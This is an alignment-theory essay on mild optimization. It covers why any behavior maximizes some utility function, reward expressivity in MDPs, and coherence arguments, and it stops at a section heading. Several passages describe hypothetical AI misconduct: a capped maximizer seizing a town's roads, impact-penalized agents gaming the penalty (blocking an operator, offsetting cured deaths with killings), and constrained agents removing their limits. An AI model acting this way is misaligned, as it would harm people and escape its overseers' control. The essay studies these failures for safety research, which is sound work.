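# Why Any Behavior Maximizes Some Utility Function, and What Makes an Optimizer Mild

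## What it means to call an agent a disguised maximizer

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, *mild optimization* means doing a task well enough without pushing toward extreme solutions for the last fraction of score. The stock example is painting a car pink. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital (a former website of explanatory articles, many on alignment), describes a mild system that paints one car pink when asked for one pink car and doesn't go on to fill the universe with pink cars. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, used car painting as the sample job for a "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that pursues short-term goals chosen by its users and has no long-term strategy of its own. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, said informally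 that the system should do enough to reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever enough but not the cleverest it could find.

Several designs aim to make an optimizer mild. A satisficer accepts any option whose value reaches a set threshold; a quantilizer picks at random from the better actions an ordinary chooser might take; a third kind of agent subtracts a penalty for the computation or effort it uses. The same objection applies to all of them. Whatever the agent does, a critic can find some quantity that its behavior maximizes and conclude that the supposedly mild agent is "really" a maximizer, though not of its stated goal.

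Anything that behaves can be called a disguised maximizer, because any history of behavior fits a utility function that ranks that history above every other. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point, following the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of advanced AI. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that only twitches, which still maximizes some utility function. It adds that others had made the general point before Shah.

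The charge and the reply are both correct, but we can't yet tell from either whether the car painter is safe to switch on.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation the agent can meet. "Paint one coat; if it rains, wait and paint again" is a small policy. A *history* is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions up to a given moment.

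A *utility function* assigns numbers to things, with higher numbers for whatever ranks higher. Much of the confusion in this area comes from not specifying what those things are. They can be outcomes (whether the car ends up pink), states (snapshots of the whole world at one time, including who controls the roads), or histories (everything that happens, in order, down to each brush stroke). Suppose two agents both end up with a pink car, one by painting it and the other by first taking over the town. A utility function over that outcome assigns both cases the same number, while a utility function over histories can assign them any two numbers.

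The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An *expected-utility maximizer* is an agent whose choice has the highest expected utility among its options. Arbital's *Other-izing* treats this as the standard assumption about agents, but an unrealistic one, because an agent with limited computing power can't work out the expected utility of every possible action. No physical agent is a maximizer in the sense of literally computing and comparing the expected utility of every option, though every agent is one in the weaker sense that its behavior maximizes some utility function.

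### Five ways to paint a car

Suppose an agent must get one car painted pink and has five plans to choose from. The figures below are illustrative. "Success" is the probability that the car ends up pink, and one unit of effort is the work of painting one coat. The last column gives the *base distribution*, the probability that an ordinary, trusted chooser would pick each plan.

| Plan | Success | Effort | Base probability |
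|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leave the car | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2. One coat | 0.95 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 3. Two coats and a check | 0.99 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 4. Build a robot to guard the paint | 0.999 | 20 | 0.0099 |
| 5. Seize the town's paint supply and roads | 0.99999 | 500 | 0.0001 |

The agent could have a utility function over outcomes that looks as modest as possible: 1 if at least one car is pink, and 0 otherwise. A thousand pink cars then score no better than one. A plan with success probability *p* has expected utility *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The success column therefore also lists the expected utilities, and a maximizer takes plan 5.

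The cap removed any reason to paint a second car, but the maximizer still has a reason to make success with the first more certain. Going from one coat to two coats and a check adds 0.04 to the probability of success for one extra unit of effort. Going from the robot to the seizure of the roads adds 0.00099 for 480 extra units, and the maximizer takes that step just as readily because its utility function doesn't include effort. If for every plan, including plan 5, there is another that uses more resources and has a slightly smaller chance of failure, the maximizer won't stop until it runs out of resources.

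Lowering the cap doesn't change this. In the forum post *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?*, utilities *U* lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 1/2. According to the post, an agent that maximizes the expected value of min(*U*, 1/2) is just a maximizer with a different utility function. In the car example, the four active plans would now score 0.475, 0.495, 0.4995 and 0.499995, so their order and the winner stay the same.

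Finishing the job doesn't end the problem either, because the agent can remain unsure that it has finished. A car painter in that position would keep buying cameras to check its work. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it appears to have made them, it always gains more from becoming surer of the count than from stopping. In Taylor and colleagues' version, with 1000 paperclips, the system uses every resource and trick it has to make sure that the count is right and that its sensors had no faults.

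The argument assumes that plan 5 would work. If the agent would probably lose a fight over the town's roads, starting one lowers its chance of a pink car, so a maximizer would stick to painting. A capped utility is therefore harmless wherever drastic measures backfire. But this safety depends on the town's ability to resist, and it disappears if the agent becomes strong enough to win.

### What the word has to explain

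"Because it's a maximizer" can be a good explanation of why the agent seized the roads. If it means that the agent ranks plans by the probability of a pink car and takes the top one, then an observer with the table could have predicted plan 5 in advance, and could also predict that the agent will fall back on plan 4 if someone blocks the roads first.

The same critic could also call the agent that paints one coat and goes home a maximizer, because its behavior maximizes a utility function over histories that gives 1 to painting one coat and going home and 0 to everything else. The label is correct in this broad sense, but it also applies to the agent that took over a town, so it can't explain why plan 5 is dangerous and plan 2 is not. The critic therefore can't show that an agent is a maximizer in the broad sense and then conclude that it poses the danger of a maximizer in the narrow sense.

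Work that draws conclusions from expected-utility maximization has to restrict what counts as a maximizer. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes an agent's utility function over outcomes to describe its final goals, and sets aside *uniform* utility functions, which assign every outcome the same utility, because its aim is to predict behavior. With a uniform function all five plans tie, so the agent counts as a maximizer whatever it does. The paper also mentions a *coherence argument* for expecting advanced agents to be maximizers. According to this argument, agents that don't maximize expected utility can be led into losses that are certain by their own standards, and optimization processes would weed out such agents. This is a more serious argument than the relabelling trick, but showing that some utility function represents an agent doesn't establish which one,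 and the danger of plan 5 depends on which one it is.

Calling an agent a disguised maximizer can be informative. Philosophers have debated satisficing using the example of selling a house, where an optimizer holds out for the best possible price and a satisficer stops when a price is good enough. *We Are Optimizers* distinguishes two sellers who both stop early. An instrumental satisficer stops because doing so fits a generally optimal use of limited time and resources, while a genuine satisficer would stop even if the time saved had no greater purpose. Calling the first seller a disguised maximizer identifies what the seller is maximizing and implies a testable prediction, that the seller would keep looking if looking took no time or resources. A car painter might work the same way. If it stops at one coat only because another would take too much effort, then reducing the effort required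 should move it down the table toward the roads, and its owner would want to know that. Saying that the second seller maximizes the utility of stopping implies no such prediction.

Settling the dispute requires a difference between the one-coat agent and the road-seizing agent that remains however their utility functions are relabelled. Three kinds of criterion might identify one. Under a *structural* criterion, mildness depends on the procedure inside the agent, such as whether it searches for the top-ranked plan and takes it. Under a *counterfactual* criterion, mildness depends on what the agent would do if conditions changed, for instance if effort became free or a sixth plan became available. Under an *outcome-based* criterion, mildness depends only on what the agent brings about, such as how far it forces the world into results that an ordinary painter would almost never produce.

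### Mild, low-impact, weak

Two other properties keep getting mixed up with mildness, partly because in easy cases all three recommend the same can of paint.

*Low impact* means carrying out a task while changing as little of the rest of the world as possible. Taylor and colleagues describe one family of proposals that compares each policy with a "null policy" in which the system does nothing. The designer picks a summary *V* of the world's key features and measures a policy's impact by how far the probability distribution of *V* under that policy diverges from its distribution under the null policy. The designer then subtracts a penalty for impact from the task's score. Seizing a town's roads would presumably incur a large penalty, which would rule out plan 5.

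But the agent is still maximizing something, now success minus impact, and it can optimize the second term as hard as the first. This can lead to plan-5 solutions to the problem of having few side effects. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that builds a house and then keeps the operator from entering it, since living there would change the operator's life and so count as impact. The Arbital article *low impact* describes the risk of an AI obscuring people's vision so that they can't notice their cars are pink, or curing cancer and then killing a corresponding number of people to keep the planetary death rate level.

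An agent can also be mild without being low impact. An agent that takes the first workable plan it thinks of is hardly trying, but its impact could still be large if that plan involves pink paint made of self-replicating nanomachines. The two properties do help each other, since any impact measure probably has a flaw, and an agent that optimizes the measure less hard is less likely to find it. This is close to the usual motive for mildness. In a short definition on the forum LessWrong, plex and TurnTrout (2020) present mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

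*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) writes Ω<sub>k</sub>(*g*, *p*) for the probability distribution over states of the world that results from an agent's optimizing, where *g* is the agent's value function over states, *p* is the distribution it starts from, and *k* is a nonnegative number for its optimizing power. The expected value of *g* never falls as *k* rises. Two agents can have the same *g* but different *k*. Mildness means keeping *k* low without changing *g*, whereas adding an impact penalty changes *g*. Similarly, *low impact* treats such a penalty as a feature of the utility function rather than of the style of optimization.

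A low *k* doesn't show that an agent is mild, because weakness also keeps *k* down. Without its robot parts and trucks, the maximizer of success from the table has only the first three plans available. It paints two coats, checks the result, and looks mild. With the equipment back, it seizes the roads. A mild agent, in the sense that matters here, could seize the roads but just paints the car. Taylor and colleagues wrote in 2016 that many AI systems of the day were mild optimizers simply because they lacked resources and capabilities, and that this would become harder to rely on as systems improved.

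Weakness can still be useful as a safeguard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that maximize a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for what people actually want. It shows that, unless the proxy is specified with an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable maximizer of expected proxy reward brings about catastrophe and does worse than it would with a policy that ignored the proxy. If the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, the same imperfect proxy can help it do better than that policy. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. Its formalism represents optimization pressure with a single parameter, λ, and lowering λ corresponds to tightening the constraints on the agent.

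Whether an agent holds back or something else holds it back may not matter for that result. It matters a lot for whether the agent is a disguised maximizer, because a constrained maximizer can have a reason to remove the constraint. More trucks, for example, mean a higher probability of a pink car. Taylor and colleagues see the same difficulty in tuning a system's capabilities until it can achieve only good-enough results. They suggest the tuning might work if designers could first make sure that the system wouldn't acquire more resources and start maximizing when it had the opportunity.

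## How to write a utility function that any behavior maximizes

For any policy, including the one-coat painter's, we can write a utility function that the policy maximizes. Rohin Shah shows how in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, so that for every history *h* we know which action comes next. Let *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent then gets 1 at every step. Any other policy differs somewhere, gets 0 there, and seems bound to end up with a lower total.

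To *rationalize* a behavior is to give a utility function under which that behavior is optimal. A utility function like *U* is *trivial* in the sense that its author derived it from the behavior it is meant to explain.

Shah notes that the construction had appeared before. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contains the earlier version. Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on reward functions learned from users' feedback, so they first had to argue that a suitable reward function exists. Let *H* be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If *H* isn't empty, they argue, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay in *H* with probability 1. Their trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to *H*. (Strictly, some policy must also be able to stay in *H*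 whatever happens in its environment.) Leike and colleagues don't claim that anyone could train an agent this way. In practice the learned model might lack the capacity to represent such a reward, or might generalize badly from the feedback.

### A painter that kicks over the can

The two versions look alike, but the reward depends on the latest action in Shah's and on the whole history in the earlier one. David Krueger, who co-wrote the earlier paper, pointed out that this difference matters when an agent's actions can end the episode.

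Suppose an agent paints cars. If the paint can is upright, the agent puts on one coat, which finishes the job and ends the episode. If the can is lying on its side, the agent mops the floor for five steps, and then the episode ends. The can starts upright.

| What the agent does | Payment for the latest action | Payment for the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| Paints one coat | 1 | 1 |
| Kicks over the can, then mops for five steps | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 |

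Kicking over the can breaks the policy, so that step gets a utility of 0. But once the can is down, the policy prescribes mopping, so Shah's *U* assigns 1 to each of the next five steps. Kicking over the can therefore maximizes *U*, even though *U* is supposed to describe this painter, who never does it. Krueger fixes this by keeping utility at 0 permanently after the first departure from the policy, as in the last column. Shah's simpler version also works if all episodes are the same length, or if they never end and later utility counts for less.

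The repair has a small drawback. After the agent has kicked over the can, every action earns 0 forever, so mopping is no better than leaving. Giving 0 for following the policy and −1 for each departure avoids both problems. Painting one coat then earns 0 in total. Kicking over the can earns −1 however long the mopping lasts, and mopping is still the best action on a wet floor.

The trick also works for utility functions defined over consequences. A forum post, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, considers the utility function that assigns 1 to the consequences an object's behavior actually causes and 0 to all others. Every object in the universe, including the can, perfectly maximizes its own function of this kind.

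### Rewards that ignore the past

A critic who needs utility over whole histories may seem to be cheating, since hardly anyone writes down goals that way. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, normally uses a tighter format, the *Markov decision process* or MDP. An MDP consists of

- a set of states *S* and a set of actions *A*
- a transition function *T*, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action
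- an initial distribution *I*, which gives the probability of starting in each state
- a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to each step on the basis of the current state, the action and the next state
- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps from now counts *γ<sup>t</sup>* times as much as one now.

"Markov" means that how the agent reached a state doesn't affect what happens next or the reward. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy *π*, written *J*(*π*), is its expected return. A policy is *stationary* if its action probabilities depend only on the current state.

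The trick still works in this format. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that for any MDP without a specified reward function, and any stationary policy *π*, some reward function makes *π* optimal. The proof penalizes the actions that *π* never takes. Let *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) be 0 if *π* takes action *a* in state *s* with positive probability, and −1 otherwise. Every action *π* takes has reward 0, so *J*(*π*) = 0. No reward is above 0, so no policy can have a value above 0, and *π* is optimal.

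For the one-coat painter, the reward is 0 for painting a bare car or for going home once the car has a coat, and −1 for every other action. With *γ* = 0.9, an agent that adds a second coat before going home gets a return of −0.9.

If *π* is deterministic, meaning that it never randomizes, Skalse and colleagues add that it is the only optimal policy. This holds if *π* visits every state, or if "optimal" means doing best from every state, including those the agent never reaches. Otherwise, it can fail. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe an environment with two states in which the agent starts in one and can never reach the other. Two policies that differ only in the unreachable state have the same value under any reward function, so neither can be the only optimal policy. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses the same counterexample,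 but it ranks policies by the outcomes they produce, which gives no basis for preferring either of these two.

### The utility function that fits everything

An even simpler option is a uniform utility function, which gives everything the same number. In an MDP, the equivalent is a constant reward *c* at every step. Every policy then has the value *c*(1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …) = *c*/(1 − *γ*), so every policy is optimal. With *c* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the value is 10 whatever the agent does.

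The same problem arises when inferring an agent's reward from its behavior, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took it up in 2000. A constant reward makes every behavior optimal, so requiring only that the observed behavior be optimal can't identify the agent's goal.

Here too, differences in episode length can cause problems. If some plans end early, a constant reward of 1 per step favors longer plans, a constant of −1 favors shorter ones, and only a constant of 0 leaves every plan tied.

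A constant utility function is uninformative because every behavior maximizes it. Very few behaviors maximize an indicator like Shah's, but only because it was written to fit behavior that was already known, so it is uninformative too.

### Random choices can only tie

Any behavior maximizes some utility function if "maximizes" allows ties. If the behavior must score higher than every alternative, this is false for agents that choose at random.

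Take a painter that picks plan 2 (one coat) with probability 3/4 and plan 3 (two coats and a check) with probability 1/4. Write *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub> for the utilities of the two plans. The painter's expected utility is

0.75*u*<sub>2</sub> + 0.25*u*<sub>3</sub>.

If *u*<sub>2</sub> and *u*<sub>3</sub> differ, the painter would do better by always choosing the plan with the higher utility. Its actual policy is optimal only if *u*<sub>2</sub> = *u*<sub>3</sub>, in which case always choosing plan 2 or tossing a fair coin between the plans is just as good. In general, expected utility is a probability-weighted average, so it equals the maximum only when every option with positive probability has the maximum utility.

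The reward function in Skalse and colleagues' proof behaves this way, since it gives no penalty for any action the policy sometimes takes, however often the policy takes it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where no Markov reward function makes "play each with equal probability" the unique optimal policy. Defining utility over histories doesn't help either, because a randomizing agent's expected utility is still an average over possible histories. A critic could assign utility to the probabilities themselves, say 1 for choosing plan 2 exactly three quarters of the time, but maximizing that number isn't expected-utility maximization, because it isn't an average over things that happen.

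This problem goes away if the agent rolls a die out in the world and the roll becomes part of the history. "Roll the die and act on the result" is then a deterministic policy, and an indicator function over histories can make it uniquely best. So for an agent that randomizes on purpose, such as a quantilizer, whether a utility function can make its behavior uniquely best depends on whether the random draw counts as part of the history.

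### Two cars, exactly one of them pink

Making one policy optimal is a weak requirement. The designer of a mild agent may want a reward function that makes several behaviors equally acceptable and all others worse, and such a function doesn't always exist.

When the agent makes only one decision, as in the five-plan table, a critic can make any group of plans optimal by giving them utility 1 and the rest 0. When the agent makes several decisions, a Markov reward can't always do this. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* states the exact rule. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains all the policies that follow the lists and no others. This is because the value of each action, if the agent acts optimally afterward, is the same for all optimal policies in an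 MDP. If two actions are both best in a state, either is optimal in combination with any of the best actions in other states.

Any requirement that ties one choice to another breaks this rule. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent on a grid that may move in any direction but must always move in the same one. Each of the four directions would have to be optimal on every square, so wandering about would be optimal too. In another of their examples, which resembles the logical function XOR ("one or the other but not both"), there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take each action in exactly one state.

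As an example of the XOR case, suppose an agent paints two cars, one after the other, each either pink or white. The owner wants exactly one pink car and doesn't mind which. The state records only which car is in front of the agent. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>1</sub> be the rewards for painting the first car pink or white, and *p*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> the rewards for the second.

| First car, second car | Acceptable? | Return |
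|---|---|---|
| Pink, white | yes | *p*<sub>1</sub> + *γw*<sub>2</sub> |
| White, pink | yes | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *γp*<sub>2</sub> |
| Pink, pink | no | *p*<sub>1</sub> + *γp*<sub>2</sub> |
| White, white | no | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *γw*<sub>2</sub> |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to *p*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*(*p*<sub>2</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. The sums are equal, so no choice of the four rewards works.

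The problem would disappear if the state also recorded the first car's color, because the reward for the second car could then depend on whether it contrasted with the first. Defining utility over histories would also solve it. Abel and colleagues know this, but keep to Markov rewards partly because they are standard in reinforcement learning and partly because rewards over histories get harder to learn as histories get longer. Three of them, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, later questioned in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (2026) whether reward maximization should come first where the Markov assumption fails, and proposed a different principle.

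But the critic can't always solve the problem by using histories. Suppose the day is rainy or sunny with equal probability, and the owner wants an agent that paints in exactly one kind of weather. Any single history contains only one kind of weather. The expected utility of the policy "paint in rain, wait in sun" is half the utility of painting in rain plus half the utility of waiting in sun, and the expected utilities of the other three policies are calculated the same way. The expected utilities of the two acceptable policies again have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so even a utility function over whole histories can't rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. The cause is the same linearity that makes random choices tie.

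### Good enough, and the order of the rest

If the owner instead requires at least one car to be pink, three of the four policies are good enough, and only white-white is bad. For all three to be exactly optimal, pink-pink must tie with pink-white, which requires *p*<sub>2</sub> = *w*<sub>2</sub>, and with white-pink, which requires *p*<sub>1</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>. But these two equalities make white-white optimal too.

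Abel and colleagues use an example of this form to separate two standards. Under the *equal* standard, all acceptable policies must be exactly optimal and the rest worse. Under the *range* standard, acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. The range standard is easy to meet here. If pink earns 1 and white earns 0, the four returns are 1 + *γ*, 1, *γ* and 0, with white-white lowest. This reward correctly separates acceptable from unacceptable policies, but an agent that maximizes it always paints both cars pink rather than being indifferent among the acceptable policies.

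To see how often this happens outside hand-picked cases, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of deterministic policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets per setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no reward function that met the equal standard. More sets had one that met the range standard. Sets whose policies differed more from one another were less likely to have a suitable reward function.

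The test works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, where each weight is the expected discounted number of times the policy collects that reward. The environment and the policy fix the weights, so requiring the chosen policies to tie and to beat the others by at least *ε* gives a list of linear conditions on the rewards. A computer can efficiently find the largest possible *ε*, and if it isn't above zero, no suitable reward function exists.

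One solution is to use more than one number. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that for every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies, there is a reward function with several components that characterizes it. For the owner who wants exactly one pink car, one component could count pink cars and another white cars, each with a minimum of one. But an agent that meets two minimums isn't maximizing a single quantity, so this doesn't justify calling it a maximizer.

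Complete rankings are harder still. Skalse and colleagues examine an MDP with two states, 0 and 1, where each action consists of choosing the next state. The agent starts in either state with probability 1/2, and *γ* = 0.5. There are four deterministic policies. Writing *r<sub>ij</sub>* for the reward for going from state *i* to state *j*, their values are:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Always go to 0 | 1.5*r*<sub>00</sub> + 0.5*r*<sub>10</sub> |
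| Always go to 1 | 0.5*r*<sub>01</sub> + 1.5*r*<sub>11</sub> |
| Stay put | *r*<sub>00</sub> + *r*<sub>11</sub> |
| Switch every time | *r*<sub>01</sub> + *r*<sub>10</sub> |

Four policies have 24 possible rankings without ties, and Skalse and colleagues find that reward functions can produce only 12 of them. Of the 12 rankings that place "always go to 0" below "always go to 1", reward functions can produce 6.

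The impossible rankings follow from the table. Whatever the rewards are, the average value of the two "always" policies equals 3/4 of the value of staying plus 1/4 of the value of switching. The "always" policies therefore can't both rank above staying and switching, or both rank below them, which rules out four of the 12 rankings. The other two impossible rankings fail because of the uneven weights. One of them, from worst to best, is always-0, switch, always-1, stay. In that ranking, the average of the "always" policies would be below the midpoint between switching and staying, but the equation puts it above the midpoint because staying has more weight. The equation also explains another result in the paper, that any reward function giving three of the policies equal value gives the fourth the same value.

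A utility function over histories could produce all 24 rankings in this environment, because every policy except "stay put" leads to some history that no other policy produces. With Markov rewards, though, an agent's whole ranking of policies might not come from any reward function, even though its top choice always maximizes one.

### What the constructions take for granted

All the constructions that single out a behavior require freedom to choose what utility depends on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assigns rewards only to final states, a restriction it calls "load-bearing". Without it, any policy is optimal for some rewards, because one can reward whatever the policy does at each step enough to outweigh all later rewards.

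For the five plans in the table, suppose utility may depend only on whether the car ends up pink, with value *a* if it does and *b* if it doesn't. A plan with success probability *p* then has expected utility *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*. If *a* is greater than *b*, the unique best plan is again number 5. If *b* is greater than *a*, it is number 1, leaving the car alone. If they are equal, all five plans tie. No utility function over this outcome makes one coat uniquely best, or even singles out the middle three plans as a group. To rationalize the one-coat painter without using a constant utility function, the critic has to let utility depend on something else, such as effort, the state of the town, or the painter's own actions.

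The constructions also assume a fixed environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments with the same states and actions, even though no single reward function suits all of them. The reward of 0 and −1 for a single policy does carry over to other environments, because it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, but it favors the same actions in each one. If someone moves the paint store across the street and the agent's state doesn't record the move, the reward still favors walking to the old address.

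Finally, the critic has to know the agent's whole policy before writing the utility function, including how the agent would respond to events that may never happen. For the history in which the paint runs out and the supplier refuses to sell more, the critic has to find out which action the agent would take before writing a 1 next to it in *U*.

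## What coherence arguments show about goals

Coherence arguments start from conditions that sensible preferences should meet and derive a utility function from them. If such an argument works, we know before seeing an advanced agent do anything that it will maximize expected utility. A critic who writes down a utility function only after seeing the agent's whole policy hasn't predicted anything. A working argument would also be a problem for a designer whose mild agent breaks one of the conditions.

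### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over *lotteries*, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Plan 2 for the car is a lottery with a 0.95 chance of a pink car and a 0.05 chance of failure. There are four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries *X* and *Y*, the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, or *Y* at least as much as *X*. If both hold, it is indifferent.
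- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, then it likes *X* at least as much as *Z*.
- *Independence*: if the agent strictly prefers *X* to *Y*, then it still does after someone mixes the same chance of *Z* into both. That is, it strictly prefers *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* to *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for every *p* between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if the agent strictly prefers *X* to *Y* and *Y* to *Z*, then some mixture of *X* and *Z* is better than *Y*, and some other mixture of them is worse than *Y*.

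According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The utilities come from the agent's attitudes to gambles. Suppose an agent ranks a pink car above a white one and a white one above a wreck. We assign the pink car utility 1 and the wreck utility 0. The axioms guarantee that for some probability *p*, the agent is indifferent between a white car for certain and a gamble with chance *p* of pink and 1 − *p* of a wreck. If *p* is 0.3, the white car has utility 0.3. Independence then lets us replace the white car with that gamble in any lottery, so an even chance of pink or white is as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 chance of pink with a wreck otherwise. Every lottery over these outcomes is equivalent to some chance of pink in this way, and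 the agent prefers the lottery with the bigger chance.

So a utility function is a compact summary of preferences. Recording an agent's choice between every pair of the five plans takes ten entries, but if its preferences are transitive, a ranked list of five is enough. With lotteries there are infinitely many pairs, and the utility function summarizes them with one number per outcome. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers. An agent that gives the wreck 1 and the pink car 0 satisfies every axiom, and in a world without chance the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking.

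### Three fruits and three pennies

The usual argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is the *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own standards. In an example from AI Impacts, an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples, which breaks transitivity. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

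The pump depends on counting the last apple as the same outcome as the first. Someone defending the agent can describe what it holds more finely:

| Stage | Coarse description | Fine description |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Apple | Apple, never traded |
| After one trade | Quince | Quince after apple |
| After two trades | Pear | Pear after quince |
| After three trades | Apple | Apple after pear |

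In the middle column, the agent's preferences are circular. In the right-hand column, they rise steadily from top to bottom. The agent liked apple-after-pear best and paid three pennies to get it. People often make purchases like this. Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly back, when the customer just wanted to visit Paris.

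The philosopher James Dreier discusses this move under the name "fine individuation" in *Rational Preference* (1996) and recognizes that it threatens to make the axioms trivial. Suppose someone chooses *X* over *Y* on Monday, *Y* over *Z* on Tuesday and *Z* over *X* on Wednesday. Under fine individuation, Monday's *Y* and Tuesday's *Y* are different options because they were offered at different times and against different alternatives. No series of choices can therefore prove that anyone's preferences are intransitive.

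John Broome had tried to limit this kind of redescription in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Maurice says that staying home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, so it is a different outcome from staying home when he could have visited Rome. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, but an apple's having come after a pear presumably isn't, so the preferences of the fruit trader's victim are still intransitive.

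That rule blocks the trick, but it relies on a judgment about what it is reasonable to care about, which the four axioms don't contain. Dreier's answer, roughly, is to ask the person. If she wasn't drawing the fine distinction herself, she was inconsistent, even if someone else could describe her choices as consistent. An AI system's behavior alone can't show whether it draws such a distinction, so we would have to trust its reports or look inside it.

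### Shah's twitching robot

Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimization removes any incoherence simple enough for people to spot, so a highly optimized agent will look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people inferred that such an agent would have goals and would be dangerous if those goals were slightly wrong. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah accepts that the agent will look like a maximizer but rejects the inference. Every policy maximizes the indicator function that rewards following it, so we can't infer anything about an agent's goals from the fact that it is a maximizer in this sense.

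He gives three examples of agents without goals. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another always takes the action whose name begins with "A". The third looks up its action for each history in a huge, randomly filled table. There is no particular way to exploit any of them, for example by getting the twitching robot to make a series of trades that lose it money.

Shah argues that limiting the worry to intelligent agents does not exclude the twitching robot, because the robot could contain machinery that predicts the future superbly but has no effect on what the robot does. He admits that nobody would build such a robot, but that is a fact about the people who build AI systems and is not part of the theorem.

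The same gap appears in the argument that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and the designer mistakenly gives a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm that results is a sore toe. The disaster argument works only if the agent is already pursuing some broad aim, such as making people's lives good, and the error is about what that aim involves.

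Requiring utility to depend on states rather than histories would make the trader's victim incoherent again, because having the apple would be the same state regardless of the trades that led to it. But Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took up the dispute in 2019, pointed out that this requirement rules out ordinary goals. If an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, no snapshot of the world in any one year shows whether she has succeeded. A pianist who wants to play a whole piece won't be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the others. The requirement also excludes preferences for services that must finish within a certain time and use only so many resources. That matters here because "paint the car, and don't make a great effort about it" is one of those preferences.

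Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's post, agrees with him about the mathematics but thinks he argues against a claim Yudkowsky didn't make. She reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent has goals, then expected-utility maximization is the right way to model it. Shah accepts that conditional. In his view, the theorem describes how an agent with goals should think, but readers had taken it to show something about which agents have goals.

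Shah and Kosoy still disagree about whether a system that plans will also have goals. Shah's example is Google Maps, which finds good routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy replies that Google Maps works within a model that people gave it, while a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any good enough model will include the fact that resources are useful. That seems right, but a system can know that trucks would help without trying to get any. It may give its owner a list of plans, including some that use trucks, and have no tendency to carry any of them out.

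### Preferences with gaps

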